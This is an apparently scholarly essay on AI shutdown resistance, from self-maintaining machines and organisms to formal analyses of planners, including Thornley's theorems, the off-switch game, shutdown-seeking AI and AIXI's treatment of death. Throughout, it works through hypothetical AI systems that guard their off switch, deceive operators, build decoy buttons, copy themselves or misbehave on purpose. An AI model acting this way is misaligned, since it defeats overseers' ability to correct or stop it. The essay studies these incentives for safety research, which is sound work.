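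Ashby knew that his machine was defenceless against sudden threats. He imagines connecting it to a relay that would release a powerful spring if the magnets passed through one particular position. The spring would drag the magnets away from the centre, but the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position. Animals fail in the same way, he says, and people who trap or poison them rely on it. An animal spits out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but swallows a poison that has no taste. Ashby also cites a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. He counts such failures in the homeostat's favour because he was trying to copy the brain, including its faults.

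### Simple systems that keep themselves running

If the modified homeostat can keep running after it is unplugged, a system can protect its own operation without planning. Several real devices and organisms do this.

A *watchdog timer* is a counter that runs separately from a computer's main program. The program has to reset the counter at regular intervals, perhaps once a second. If the program hangs, the resets stop, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the computer. The watchdog detects only whether the resets arrive, so it misses a program that has gone badly wrong but still sends them. It can't respond to a power cut that also stops the counter. It also can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. If an engineer kills the program but forgets to disable the watchdog, the computer may restart and run the program again. Like the heater's timer, the watchdog brings the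 stopped state inside the basin, although it contains no description of the engineer's intentions.

A *backup battery* keeps a machine running through a power cut. In one common design, a circuit monitors the mains voltage and switches the machine to the battery when the voltage drops. In a simpler design with no monitor, the battery and the mains both feed the machine, and current flows from the battery whenever the mains voltage falls below the battery's. Busseniers and colleagues call this buffering, and it shows that a system can protect itself against a threat without sensing it. But a battery doesn't help if someone presses the machine's power button, and in a long power cut it only delays the shutdown. A 300 watt-hour battery will run a 100-watt machine for three hours.

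In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that became known as tortoises. They steered by a light-sensitive cell, heading toward moderate light and turning away from bright light. Their hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp. A tortoise with a full battery approached the hutch but turned away when the light became too bright. As the battery ran down, the robot's circuits became less sensitive, so it responded to the lamp as if it were dimmer and could go all the way in and reach the charger.

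The tortoise needed no separate battery gauge, because its weakening battery changed how it steered. A lamp marked the charger, but a similar lamp elsewhere could attract the tortoise just as well, and its battery might run flat there. A person could also pick up a tortoise and switch it off without resistance.

Flint points out in *The ground of optimization* that no machine can recover from dismemberment as a tree does when it grows back from its stump. In many species, the growing shoots send a hormone down the trunk that keeps the lower buds dormant. Felling the tree removes the source of the hormone, so the buds begin to grow, using food stored in the roots. Like a watchdog timer, the stump responds to the absence of a signal. It can't regrow if someone digs out the roots or poisons the cut surface, and repeated cutting eventually uses up the stored food. Many conifers, however, don't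 regrow from a stump at all.

Regrowth does not make a tree any harder to fell. It only undoes the damage later, from the part left alive underground.

The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard uses a candle flame as an example of *self-maintenance*, because the flame helps to maintain the conditions it needs. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it and makes hot air rise, which draws in fresh oxygen. But the flame can't do anything different when the wax is running out. A bacterium, by contrast, keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar around it is rising, and tumbles and sets off in a new direction when the concentration falls. Bickhard calls this *recursive self-maintenance*, because the bacterium switches between activities in a way that keeps it going as conditions change.

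The bacterium senses how the concentrations of certain chemicals change over time, and these are not always a good guide to what it needs. In one of Bickhard's examples, it swims toward saccharin, which affects it the same way as sugar but gives it no energy. It will not turn away from a poison that its receptors don't detect.

### Familiar signs and new threats

In each of these systems, a designer or natural selection has linked some change to a response that usually helps. A missing reset leads to a restart, and a missing hormone leads to new shoots. Such systems can also deal with new threats, if those threats cause a change that already triggers a helpful response. A watchdog will restart a computer after a bug that no programmer foresaw, and a stump will sprout after a cut from a chainsaw, though chainsaws are too recent to have shaped the response. The homeostat coped with the glass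 fibre because the fibre made the magnets swing out, and the machine already had a response to that.

A system of this kind can therefore deal with a new threat, but only if the threat produces a familiar sign. It also responds when the sign appears without its usual cause, as the bacterium does when it swims toward saccharin.

A longer list of responses does not remove this limit. Ashby quotes the zoologist H. S. Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. Jennings released a cloud of grains of carmine, a red dye, onto its feeding disc. At first the animal carried on as normal, then it bent to one side. When the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the water current from its cilia, which threw the grains off. Next it contracted into its tube, where it was safe but could not feed. After many contractions it broke free and swam away to make a new tube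 elsewhere.

Ashby sees a close resemblance between *Stentor*'s behaviour and an ultrastable system, since the behaviour keeps changing until the irritation stops. The sequence of responses does not depend on what causes the irritation, but the irritation has to last long enough for the animal to go through them. Something that killed *Stentor* at once would get no response.

A machine like the homeostat would take too long to find protection against every kind of shutdown by blindly changing its wiring, even if every stop were only an interruption. Ashby supposes that each setting has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that the machine needs one second on average to find a setting for a single environment. Finding one that works in three environments takes about a minute and a half, and finding one for twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. He concludes that our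 brains can't work this way, and goes on to study systems whose parts can adapt separately. How systems learn from repeated interruptions that they survive is a separate question.

A designer could build in a particular defence so that the machine would not have to search for one. If a sensor beside the plug detected an approaching hand and slid a bolt across, the machine would resist that shutdown attempt before losing any power. It would not resist someone who went to the fuse box unless the designer had protected that as well. Reaching for the plug and reaching for the fuse have little in common except that both lead to the machine stopping, so a machine that responded to both without a separate sensor for each would have to predict that outcome.

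### Whose goals they are

A watchdog keeps a computer running for the people who installed it, while a bacterium keeps itself running. Some philosophers think this makes the bacterium's goals its own. They belong to the *enactive* school, which holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things sustain themselves.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, argue that if a designer completely specifies a system, and the system can't rebuild itself, then its goals are the designer's. They note that roboticists call machines autonomous for many reasons, including that they recharge themselves, but they don't think recharging is enough. They define an autonomous system as a set of processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Each process must depend on at least one of the others, and each must be *precarious*,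 meaning it would tend to run down if separated from the whole. A living cell's metabolism is the clearest example. They don't rule out an artificial autonomous system, but its designer would have to create conditions in which a system could form and sustain itself.

The homeostat fails this test. Its magnets, coils and switches last for years without power, so if someone unplugs it for a year and then plugs it back in, the switches are still in their last positions and it can resume with the same wiring. Most cells break down if they go without energy for long enough, and restoring the supply doesn't revive them. This precariousness is a good reason why organisms have evolved so many defences against stopping, while engineers can leave most machines without any.

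Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use self-maintenance to explain what it means for part of an organism, or an action, to go wrong. They base a trait's function on how the organism works now, whereas the more usual account defines it as the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on this to maintain itself, and the heart depends on the rest of the body in turn.

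They extend this idea to behaviour. A habit strengthens the neural and bodily structures that produce it. They write that a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but that a web of interdependent habits can have its own conditions for survival. An action can then go wrong by disrupting the web, even if it doesn't harm the body.

The obvious objection is that a thermostat has a goal but does nothing to maintain itself. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* says the simplest way to understand goal-directedness is as the suppression of deviations from a fixed goal state, and gives a room with a thermostat as its standard example. Ashby similarly shows a record of a water bath whose temperature follows the thermostat's setting each time someone changes it, as if the setting were a goal. He also argues that an automatic anti-aircraft gun, which corrects its aim by comparing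 the positions of the target and its own shell-bursts, behaves no differently from one with a human operator. If these machines have goals, a system can have a goal without maintaining itself.

Principia Cybernetica Web accepts that designers give thermostats their goals, whereas natural selection has built the goal of survival into organisms. The enactive philosophers can accept that a thermostat has a goal, as long as nobody claims that the goal is the thermostat's own. The two sides still disagree about whether a system must maintain itself to have a goal of its own, as the enactive philosophers believe, or needs only the right kind of control.

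Whether a system will counter its own shutdown does not depend on whether it has goals of its own in the enactive sense. A watchdog timer and a backup battery have no such goals, yet they can keep a machine running when someone is trying to stop it. Living things do have such goals, but they don't always act to preserve themselves. Busseniers and colleagues point out that systems sometimes have goals that are independent of their survival or even opposed to it. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its colony usually dies as a result.

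## When a planner has reason to prevent its shutdown

A *planner* chooses actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them. A planner that predicts someone is about to switch it off has a reason to prevent this only if it ranks a future in which it keeps running above one in which it stops.

### The instrumental argument

The usual example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2008) argues that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers took great care, and expects such systems to have a drive toward self-protection. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the reason: a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, restates this in terms of expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes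 weighted by their probabilities. An unplugged robot plays no more games, so that future has very low utility, and preventing it becomes a subgoal. If the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, stopping the roboticist permanently also becomes a subgoal, because a utility function that counts only chess gives murder no negative weight.

The robot's only final goal is chess, and *continuation* (its own future operation) matters only as a means to that goal, so none of this requires a survival instinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the point as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that certain means, including self-preservation, would help agents with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

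The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch becomes a subgoal. He says the same of curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, and expects it of "more or less *any* definite objective". Conitzer (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and points out that the words "more or less" are important.

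In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue that a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips has an incentive to preserve itself, provided it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips if it were destroyed. The argument depends on that prediction, and the system could instead predict that its destruction would not reduce the number of paperclips. Even if it does predict a reduction, protecting itself may lose more paperclips than it saves.

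### Comparing two futures

Suppose a planner expects someone to shut it down with probability g if it leaves the switch alone. It can also guard the switch, perhaps by locking a door, which lowers the probability to f. Let V_on and V_off be the values it assigns to the futures in which it keeps running and in which it is off. These values are just the numbers it uses to rank futures, and guarding the switch reduces either one by c. V_off need not be zero, because the planner's goal may still be achieved without it.

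The expected values of the two choices are:

- leaving the switch alone: gV_off + (1 − g)V_on
- guarding it: fV_off + (1 − f)V_on − c

Subtracting the first from the second shows that guarding wins only if

(g − f)(V_on − V_off) > c

A planner has reason to guard its off switch when the reduction in the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value it would lose by being off, is greater than the value it gives up by guarding. Suppose that guarding reduces the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 but takes away 1 unit of value, and that the planner values continuing to run at 10 and being off at 2. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 6 and guarding it is worth 8.2, so the planner guards it.

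| V_on | V_off | (g − f)(V_on − V_off) | Compared with a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | guarding wins |
| 10 | 9 | 0.4 | guarding loses |
| 10 | 14 | −1.6 | guarding loses even if it is free |

The second row could describe a coffee robot with an equally good robot standing by. If someone switches off the first robot, the coffee still arrives, but a little later. With these probabilities, guarding is worthwhile only if V_on exceeds V_off by more than 2.5. A planner can therefore have a goal, predict its shutdown and know how to prevent it, but still do nothing because achieving the goal doesn't depend enough on the planner staying on.

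In the third row, the planner prefers to be shut down. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes such a case, in which two AIs share a goal and the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself so the more capable one can take over. If this planner could make its shutdown certain at a loss of 1, it would gain 0.5 × 4 = 2 in return, so the attempt would be worth making.

The probabilities matter as much as the values. If the chance of shutdown is only 2%, a planner with values of 10 and 2 can gain at most 0.16 by guarding, which does not justify giving up 1 to do so. If it cannot lower the chance of shutdown, f equals g and the left side is zero, however much it values continuing to run. This limits what people can learn from watching a planner leave its switch alone, because it may do so only because its best method of guarding means giving up 4. If it later finds a method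 that means giving up only 1, it will guard the switch. Greater ability can therefore produce shutdown resistance by lowering c or f, even if the planner values continuation no more than before.

### Rewards that arrive late

Many planners give less weight to later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its full value, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a planner will receive a reward of 10 in 20 steps if it is still running and nothing if it is off. With γ = 0.99, it values staying on at 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. Using the same probabilities and cost as before, the left side of the inequality is about 3.3, so the planner guards the switch. With γ = 0.9, staying on is worth only about 1.2 and the left side is about 0.5, so the planner leaves the switch alone.

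The two planners have the same reward function and make the same predictions. The break-even discount factor is about 0.933. The planner with γ = 0.9 would also guard the switch if the reward were no more than 13 steps away. Lowering the discount factor therefore shortens the period over which continuation is worth protecting, but does not make a planner indifferent to shutdown.

Discounting future rewards heavily also makes a planner less useful, whether or not anyone tries to switch it off. The planner with γ = 0.9 would not give up a reward of 2 now for a guaranteed reward of 10 in 20 steps, so it would be a poor choice for any slow project.

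### Thornley's theorem

The inequality assumes that a planner assigns a number to every future. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These choices change the probability of a press, but nothing else about the futures that follow. The agent ranks *lotteries*, each of which is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

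1. Its ranking of two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose or get after each action and judges the action accordingly.
3. It does not care whether it has tried to influence the button. If two futures differ only in that respect, it ranks them equally.
4. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not care how a larger lottery divides probability between them.
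5. Its rankings are transitive. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will reliably try to prevent or cause the press, whichever it prefers.

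The proof treats each of the three actions as a mixture of the same two outcomes, continuing to run and being off. The second condition lets the agent see its actions this way. The third and fourth ensure that only the probabilities matter, and the sixth makes the agent choose the action most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers. This corresponds to the inequality with c = 0, which any positive difference between V_on and V_off satisfies.

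Ashby's homeostat fails the second condition, since it predicts nothing. Thornley doubts that an agent that fails it could be useful.

The theorem does not determine what an agent will do if it has no preference between continuing to run and being off. Thornley's second theorem suggests that such indifference will be rare in useful agents. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it cannot also be indifferent between that short run and a long run with three, because it would then have to be indifferent between the two long runs. Each short run can therefore be matched with at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairs.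 In each of the other 30, it prefers either the longer run or the shorter one.

This result also requires *completeness*, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Without it, an agent may lack a preference between a short run and several different long ones. Thornley is exploring this as a possible way to build agents that don't interfere with the shutdown button.

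In practice, interfering with a shutdown button takes time and resources. Thornley's third theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes give up progress toward their goal now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and that more patient agents will give up more. For example, one of his agents would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown at the second step if that lets it discover the 101.

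Designers might try to break the third condition by training the planner to avoid interfering with the switch. In the example with values of 10 and 2, an aversion worth 5 would raise the penalty for guarding from 1 to 6. The planner would then leave the switch alone, because the expected gain of 3.2 is less than 6.

Thornley gives two reasons not to rely on this aversion. It might be too weak. If the planner found an opportunity that raised V_on to 100, the left side would be 39.2 and the planner would guard the switch anyway. It might also be too narrow. An agent that had learned not to block the button could still mislead the person about to press it, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Any method outside the aversion would still lower the planner's expected value by only 1. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either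 failure.

### Counting the goals that training allows

Whether any of this applies to a trained agent depends on its goal, which Thornley's theorem does not specify. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that an agent can never leave a shutdown state, so entering one rules out every other outcome. Alexander Turner and colleagues averaged over possible goals and proved that optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown. But training does not pick an agent's goal from the full range of possible goals.

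Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning those under which everything it learned to do in training was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can either shut down or move to other states it has never visited. Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose a goal gives a one-time reward of 20 for shutdown and a reward of 1 per step in each of three states where the agent could stay forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in one of those states is worth 10 on arrival, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the 20 with the 1 for any of the three states, staying there is worth 200 and shutting down only 1. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour avoiding it.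 More generally, if there are n states that the agent can keep returning to, and the discount factor is high enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead it to avoid shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, and their conclusion depends heavily on some of them. They assume that rewards are never negative and that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. If every state, including shutdown, instead had a reward of −1, staying on forever would be worth −10 and shutting down only −1, so the agent would shut down.

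In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires are biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving their desires. These biases are more specific than a general drive to survive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions about trained systems from theorems about optimal ones, and notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimize reward. It leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

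### What a request to stop can change

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks all these arguments need further assumptions before they support serious concern about catastrophe. He questions whether it is hard to build a competent agent that would let people shut it down when it was about to cause an existential catastrophe. A robot that guards its off switch while fetching coffee would not settle that question.

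His first objection is that an agent may have several goals. Staying on may help it fetch coffee, but if it also aims to respect what people want, evading a shutdown would work against that aim. To tell whether staying on serves its goals overall, we need to know what the other goals are and how much weight each has. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an agent with those goals has a reason to let people stop it.

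A general respect for people's wishes adds to the cost of guarding in the inequality, as the trained aversion does. One advantage is that it would cover both a decoy button and a misleading argument, since both go against what the person wants. It could still be too weak if the planner had enough to gain by continuing to run.

Thorstad's second objection is that Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that nobody has asked to stop, and a request can change what an agent prefers. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat the thing than not, but once Thorstad asks, it prefers to drop it and does. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence, and should make the agent more confident that carrying on will end badly.

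Suppose staying on is worth 10 to a planner if all is well and −100 if something has gone badly wrong, while being off is worth 2. The planner starts with a 1% credence that something is wrong, so V_on, the expected value of staying on, is 8.9. This is more than 2, so the planner acts to prevent shutdown. Suppose also that its operator asks for a shutdown 90% of the time when something is wrong, but only 5% of the time when all is well. By Bayes' rule, a request raises the planner's credence that something is wrong to about 15%. V_on then falls to about −7, and the planner prefers to be off.

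But if the operator also asks for a shutdown half the time when all is well, perhaps to save electricity, a request raises the planner's credence only to about 1.8%. V_on is still about 8, so the planner guards the switch. The request also makes a press more likely. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as a result, the left side of the inequality rises from about 2.4 to 4.8, which gives the planner more reason to guard the switch. A request is stronger evidence that something is wrong when people rarely ask for a shutdown without good cause.

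The planner must also count the disaster as a loss. For a robot that values only chess, an operator's alarm about a threat to human life is little evidence of how many games it will play. Thorstad replies that defenders of the catastrophic argument would have to show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. He notes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him, and he doesn't think the difficulty of making agents always do what we want establishes such confusion or unconcern.

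### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, models a robot that wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without oversight, switch itself off, or let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human is somewhat rational, the robot's uncertainty gives it an incentive to let the human decide.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to an action being worth 10 to the human and a 40% probability to it being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Acting without oversight has an expected value of 2. Letting the human decide has an expected value of 6 if she always judges correctly, because she allows the action only when it is good. The off switch is useful to this robot because it lets the human correct the robot's mistakes.

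If the human makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, letting her decide is still worth 3. If she is wrong half the time, it is worth only 1, so the robot does better by acting without oversight. In this example, the robot leaves the decision to her only if her chance of being wrong is lower than the chance that the action is harmful. If the robot learned more and became 95% sure the action was good, it would therefore bypass a human who was wrong 10% of the time, even though its only goal was still to achieve what she wanted.

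Later work found the same pattern in more general settings. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

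The philosopher Sven Neth also doubts that the game guarantees a working off switch, and Thorstad acknowledges his paper, *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), as a challenge to this approach. Conitzer raises the more practical difficulty that letting people decide works well only if they can judge when to shut an AI down and then act on that judgement. He thinks people may fail at either, because an AI may be hard to assess and they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. The chess robot poses a different problem, because the game assumes that the robot's goal is to satisfy the human.

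### New situations and the price of caution

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals that fit the training are equally likely. He imagines a person who has learned not to steal and finds someone's pet albino snake unattended. She will walk away, even if she has never seen an albino snake. But if every goal that fits her experience were equally likely, she would be no more likely to walk away than to steal it, and each additional thing she could do with the snake would make walking away less likely. Thorstad argues that current AI systems, like people, learn general features such as theft and apply them to new cases. An agent might similarly learn to honour shutdown requests and do so in new situations.

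This is a strong objection to the equal-likelihood assumption, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the right lesson. Krakovna and Kramar describe an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Training had strongly shaped the agent's behavior in the new situation, but the agent had learned the wrong feature. An agent that met shutdown requests only after finishing its tasks might likewise learn to stop when a task is done rather than when someone asks. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that including more could improve safety, but says that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does not establish this.

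Thorstad also warns that overestimating the problem could lead designers to make agents needlessly less useful. His example is work by Cullen and colleagues, which builds on Thornley's idea of dropping completeness. They trained agents in small grid worlds to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent does not rank a longer future above a shorter one, so it has no reason to prevent its shutdown.

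In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it by three. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect two coins. An agent trained by Cullen and colleagues' method chooses at random between the short game and the long one, no matter how many coins the long game offers. Cullen and colleagues recognize this drawback. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how often an agent would otherwise resist shutdown and how much harm that would do.

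### An agent whose goal is to be off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work from such an AI, its designers might lock its shutdown button in a safe protected by a cryptographic code and offer it access in return for completing tasks. As long as the AI couldn't crack the code, doing the tasks would be its best route to shutdown. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so its goal would act as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

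This agent may plan as well as Omohundro's chess robot. It predicts the consequences of its actions, considers whether it will keep running, and may overcome difficult obstacles. But because V_off is greater than V_on, guarding the switch would lower the value it expects, even if doing so used no resources.

One problem with the proposal is that the AI might behave badly on purpose so that people switch it off, which would make it dangerous, useless or both. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding with a slow shutdown, which would reduce the AI's computing power until it could no longer misbehave but was not quite off. Doing the work might then be a better way to get shut down. They also accept that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

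An AI that seeks a temporary shutdown could still resist a permanent one. If it also had a secondary goal, such as making paperclips, a permanent shutdown would prevent it from pursuing that goal later. It might therefore set up cyber defences before shutting down, so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off.

Small errors in training could also make an AI resist shutdown again. Suppose designers reward an AI for pressing its shutdown button, and it comes to value the press rather than the shutdown that follows. Goldstein and Robinson point out that it would then have an incentive to disable the button's effect, so that it could press the button without shutting down.

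## What a system must represent to act against shutdown

The inequality for guarding a switch assumes a planner that predicts its shutdown, what would follow from it, and how its own actions would change the probability of shutdown. A real planner may lack one or more of these predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need not reproduce every detail of the world, only selected properties that matter for its purpose. A delivery robot, for example, could have a perfect map of a building but no representation of its own off switch.

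For a planner to act against shutdown because of what it predicts, four conditions seem necessary:

- *Stopping*: its own operation appears in its model as something that can stop.
- *Consequence*: it predicts that the stop would affect its target.
- *Influence*: it predicts that some action it could take would affect the stop.
- *Reach*: its predictions extend past the stop, and it makes them while there is still time to act.

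### A parcel and a person with a switch

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to a flat. A delivery is worth 10, minus 0.1 for every minute it takes, and a parcel that never arrives is worth nothing. The robot can go through the corridor, which takes 10 minutes, or through the courtyard, which takes 20. A person with a remote switch stands halfway along the corridor and permanently shuts the robot down on 40% of trips. The courtyard route is out of the switch's range. The robot has to choose at the start, because the corridor door locks behind it.

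A completed trip along the corridor is worth 9, so the corridor is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 on average. The courtyard is worth 8. A robot with an accurate model therefore goes through the courtyard, although it has no rule about avoiding the person and places no value on staying switched on.

If the robot's model treats the person as an obstacle and has no state in which the robot is off, the corridor appears to be worth 9, so the robot takes it and loses four parcels in ten.

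Suppose instead that the robot does predict the stop, but a standby robot would pick up the parcel at once and deliver it just as quickly. The corridor is then worth 9 whether or not the person uses the switch.

Or suppose the switch works throughout the building, and the person is equally likely to use it on either route. The corridor is worth 5.4 and the courtyard 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the robot takes the corridor even though it predicts a 40% chance of losing the parcel.

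Finally, suppose the robot predicts only four minutes ahead and scores each route as if the rest of the trip will go smoothly. The stop comes at minute five, so the robot leaves it out of the comparison. A minute into the corridor, the robot can predict the stop, but the door has already locked.

| Condition removed | Predicted value of corridor | Predicted value of courtyard | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
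| None | 5.4 | 8 | courtyard |
| Stopping: no off state in the model | 9 | 8 | corridor |
| Consequence: a standby robot finishes the trip | 9 | 8 | corridor |
| Influence: the switch works on both routes | 5.4 | 4.8 | corridor |
| Reach: predictions end at minute four | 9 | 8 | corridor |

In the last four rows, the robot passes the person, but not always because its model is faulty. With a standby robot or a building-wide switch, the model is accurate and the corridor is the better route. The model is incomplete when it has no off state or too short a reach, and the robot then loses parcels it could have delivered.

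### How AIXI can die

A well-known worry about AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is that it could fail the stopping condition despite being extremely intelligent. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the theory behind AIXI, which draws on computer science, statistics, economics and philosophy. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could do this. After each action, the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward.

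None of AIXI's hypotheses about the world can include AIXI itself, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. A robot with the same design might see a hammer coming down on its processor and predict only what its camera will show next.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find a place for death in AIXI's mathematics. Each hypothesis works like a program that outputs percepts, and some programs stop producing output. The probabilities of all the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a *semimeasure*. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

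L = 1 − (the sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

If the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to 0.6, for example, the agent has a 40% chance of dying at that step. Death here means that no percept arrives. AIXI needs a new percept before it can choose its next action, so it never acts again.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that if this state has a reward of zero, every policy has the same value under both models. An agent defined without such a state therefore still behaves as if death were worth zero. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. To meet the stopping condition, then, a planner needs only predictions that allow for an end, not a concept of itself.

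Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. Martin and colleagues show that, because of the hidden zero, it can change the behavior of AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment. AIμ avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative.

The parcel robot's designer could easily make this mistake. Suppose she replaces the original scoring with a penalty of 1 for every minute until delivery. As long as the parcel always arrives, both rules favour faster trips. But a robot that stops at minute five collects no further penalties, so its total is −5, compared with −10 for completing the corridor and −20 for the courtyard. The robot now does best if the person shuts it down. To restore the original behaviour, the designer would have to give an undelivered parcel an explicit score of −100.

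Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson later made a similar suggestion with shutdown-seeking AI.

### Surviving as misleading evidence

AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to learn what its environment is like, and it learns to underestimate its risk of dying. Every risky hypothesis, meaning one that gives AIXI some chance of dying, has a safe counterpart that redistributes the probability of death among the percepts but otherwise makes the same predictions. Each time AIXI survives a risky step, the safe hypothesis gains weight relative to the risky one. Only AIXI's death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes eventually falls to zero,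 however dangerous the path is.

A parcel robot that learned in this way would soon stop avoiding the person. Suppose it gives equal weight to the hypotheses that the person shuts it down on 40% of trips along the corridor and that the person never does. It estimates the risk at 20%, so the corridor is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and the robot chooses the courtyard. The courtyard then closes for two days, and the robot makes two trips past the person without being shut down. The probability it assigns to the first hypothesis falls from 50% to about 26%, and its estimate of the risk falls to about 10.6%. The corridor is now worth just over 8, so the robot keeps using it after the courtyard reopens, although the true risk is still 40%.

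If the courtyard had never closed, the robot would have kept avoiding the person and learned nothing about the risk. Martin and colleagues give a similar example, in which one action always keeps the agent alive and the other takes it off a cliff. They write that AIXI learns that it "will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal", because it never jumps and so never gathers evidence that jumping is safe.

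These results only partly answer the worry about AIXI. AIXI can assign a probability to its percepts ending and connect that ending with a particular action. But it can't learn the connection from its own death, so it must either start with enough weight on the right hypothesis or find evidence elsewhere. A robot that had seen people switch off other robots might infer that its own switch would turn it off. Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently.

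### An incentive to control the switch

The consequence and influence conditions concern how a shutdown connects to the planner's target and to its actions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies such connections with *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs with one kind of node for an agent's decision, another for the utility it tries to maximize, and a third for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

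In the parcel robot's diagram, one arrow runs from the choice of route to whether the person shuts the robot down, and another runs from shutdown to the value of the delivery. A third runs directly from the route to the value of the delivery, because the courtyard route takes longer.

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* by asking whether an agent can affect its expected utility by way of a particular variable X. Start with the best policy and its expected utility, E[U]. Then give X the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. Write the resulting utility as U_{X_d}. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

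E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

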